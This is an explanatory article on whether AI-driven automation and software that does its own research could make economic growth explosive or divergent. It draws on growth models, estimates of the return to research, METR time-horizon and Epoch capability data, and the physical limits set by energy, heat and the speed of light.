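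The limit rises as machines take over more tasks, at a rate that depends on the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues considered the case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If f falls 2% a year and σ is 1/2, the limit rises about 4% a year. Growth is then exponential, even though the share of automated tasks approaches 100%.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead considered automating a constant number of tasks each year, such as 1% of the original total. Output could then be at most 100 times its original level after 90 years and 10,000 times after 99, with no limit after 100. A small difference in how automation proceeds therefore separates steady growth from an explosion. Automating a constant number each year seems less likely, because engineers tend to automate easy tasks first and the last few may be much harder than the rest.

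The history of computing supports the idea that scarce inputs hold back growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speeds rose about 10^11-fold after the Second World War while economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls such inputs "weak links" and expects them to slow any acceleration, though he thinks one is distinctly possible.

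Good ideas may also be rare, which would limit even a superintelligent machine. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond with fewer and fewer fish, where a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". They add that if each innovation makes the last one obsolete almost at once, nobody can profit from an innovation for long, and firms may stop paying for the human part of research.

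### Explosive growth without a divergence

Several economists and AI researchers have therefore asked the more practical question of whether growth could become about ten times faster than it is now. In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave it a 30% probability this century if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years instead of the present 20 or more. A constant 30% rate would be ordinary exponential growth.

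Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. One of their arguments needs no improvement in technology at all. If an economy can build workers as it builds machines, its growth rate depends on how much a worker costs. They calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost per worker, in dollars, is below

150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

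That was also their estimate of the cost. They assumed that a program as capable as a person needs as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations per second, and they used 2023 prices. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude. At 10^16 operations per second, a worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. They left out robot bodies and the effect of soaring demand on chip prices. All the world's computers at the time could have run at most about 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force.

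How long automation takes also matters. A hundredfold rise in output averages 30% a year only if it happens in less than 18 years. Spread over 80 years, it averages about 6%. The fastest growth recorded in a large economy is far below 30%. China grew about 10% a year for long periods, and about 15% in its best years.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, slow automation, scarce land and energy, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. On regulation, they pointed out that England banned the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway. They judged most of the main objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being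 right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. They noted that the real objections are not independent, which lowers that figure.

### Software that does its own research

Good and Solomonoff had imagined machines that improve machines, and software is where such a loop could run fastest, because a better program needs no new factory. Suppose programs do all the research on AI software, and the stock of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same machines, so research effort R is proportional to software efficiency A. Jones's research equation then gives

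growth rate of A = c·A^(λ + φ − 1)

This is the growth equation with B = λ − (1 − φ). Software diverges in finite time if B is above zero, which is true if the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), is above 1.

Take λ = 1, which means that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and r = 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 41% more research than the last. But twice as many researchers are now at work, so it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the total is

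1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.25 + … = 3.4 years

The table gives the results for other values of r.

| Return to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Divergence, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | never |
| 1 | equally long | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 as long | after 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 as long | after 3.4 years |
| 5 | 0.57 as long | after 2.3 years |

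If r is 2, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes half a day. Developers need longer than that to train and test a new model. If each doubling took at least a month, efficiency would rise 256-fold in the first 3.2 years and then double every month, a rate no industry has approached.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) used a simpler model, much like Moravec's, in which growth turns from exponential to hyperbolic once machines match and replace human engineers. If human engineers double machine performance every 18 months, the divergence comes about two years after the changeover. Kendiukhov also pointed out that the trend before the changeover would look the same if growth afterwards were only double-exponential. An exponential record of progress by human engineers therefore cannot show whether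 growth would diverge once machines took over.

### Estimates of the return to research

Published data give values of r both below and above 1. The figure for the American economy is 0.32, while the chip figures of Bloom and colleagues correspond to an r of about 5.

For AI software, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an r of about 1. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (getting the same performance from less computing) by that of research effort, and assume that both triple every year. But the estimates of efficiency growth they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all the methods used in training. If effort triples each year, those estimates put r between 0.4 and 2.1. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 2.1 software diverges within a few years.

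An r above 1 may not be enough for divergence, because research needs experiments as well as researchers. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments. If the stock of computers is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2 for divergence. Economists' attempts to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of experiments have so far been inconclusive.

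Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Before reaching that limit, efficiency gains could look like the start of hyperbolic growth.

A wider loop might make up for these limits, because better AI can improve chip design and earn income that pays for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

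Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the technological and economic loops together. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. This suggests that little automation outside software might be needed, but the date depends on returns that nobody has measured at such speeds.

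### Whether doubling times are shrinking

If AI research had already entered a hyperbolic phase, each doubling of AI capability should take less time than the last. The best-known measure of capability is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

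In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The table shows some of the models, and its last figure comes from the Anthropic article *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
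| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 months |

Progress clearly sped up around 2024 or 2025, but the table shows no further acceleration after that. If each doubling had taken 0.71 times as long as the last, models would have reached a 12-hour horizon about three months after GPT-5 instead of six. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave 4.2 months for a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, and Favaro and Clark gave roughly four months.

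The data are too rough to exclude a mild acceleration. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the table may mix old and new figures. Lowering only GPT-5's horizon by 20% would change the last two doubling times to 4.0 and 2.9 months, which would look like continued acceleration.

METR's tasks have also become too short for the strongest models. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they could not show whether doubling times shrank again during 2026.

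A time horizon could also diverge without capability, technology or output doing so. A model that could complete half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, but it might still work slowly, cost a lot and fail the other half.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests, shows a similar trend and has no such ceiling yet. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, which is about 16 points a year.

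The index has no natural zero, so it has no doubling time of its own, but it can be converted to effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises about 6.5 points each time effective computing grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A rise of 14 points a year therefore means that effective computing grows almost ninefold a year, doubling about every four months. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective computing. Much of that growth comes from buying more computers, which would not count as software improving itself.

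Evidence from inside the companies shows much more use of AI, but a smaller effect on progress. Favaro and Clark report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in progress and did not find one. Counting lines of code probably exaggerates the gain, since writing code is only part of research and AI systems can easily produce more code than a project needs.

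Cunningham and colleagues combined these measurements into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without extra people or computers. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which they put at 1
- the percentage by which one more point on Epoch's index raises research effort
- the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, which is 6.5

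The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9% per point. That makes the product about 0.56, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. For the product to reach 1, the same 16-point rise would have needed to make researchers almost twelve times as productive.

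The fourfold estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point. But the gain per point could have risen recently, which the average would not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain was about 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

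The return to research, r, may have changed as well. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency still triples each year, r has fallen below 1.

### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Output would reach physical limits before it could diverge. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it equalled the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They use about a quarter of the usual figure for sunlight and about twice the usual figure for energy use. The usual figures would allow growth by a factor of almost nine thousand. Land might run out sooner, since built-up areas already cover about 1.5% of habitable land.

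Waste heat is a tighter limit than the supply of sunlight on energy from other sources, such as nuclear fusion. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Using a thousand times as much would add about a sixth to the 1.2 × 10^17 watts that the Earth absorbs from the Sun and has to radiate back into space. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would warm by about 4% of its absolute temperature, or roughly 10°C.

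At 30% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 26 years. If it followed the hyperbolic schedule above, with the first doubling taking one year and each later one taking 0.71 times as long as the one before, it would get there in ten doublings, which take 3.3 years. The date of divergence would be 39 days later.

Greater efficiency would postpone the limit, but only briefly on a hyperbolic schedule. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computer operation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s. A thousandfold reduction in the energy needed per unit of output would allow ten more doublings, but these would take less than 38 days.

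The speed of light would limit growth much later. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so growth that doubles in less time than that cannot involve the whole world at once. On this schedule, the 59th doubling would be the first that short.
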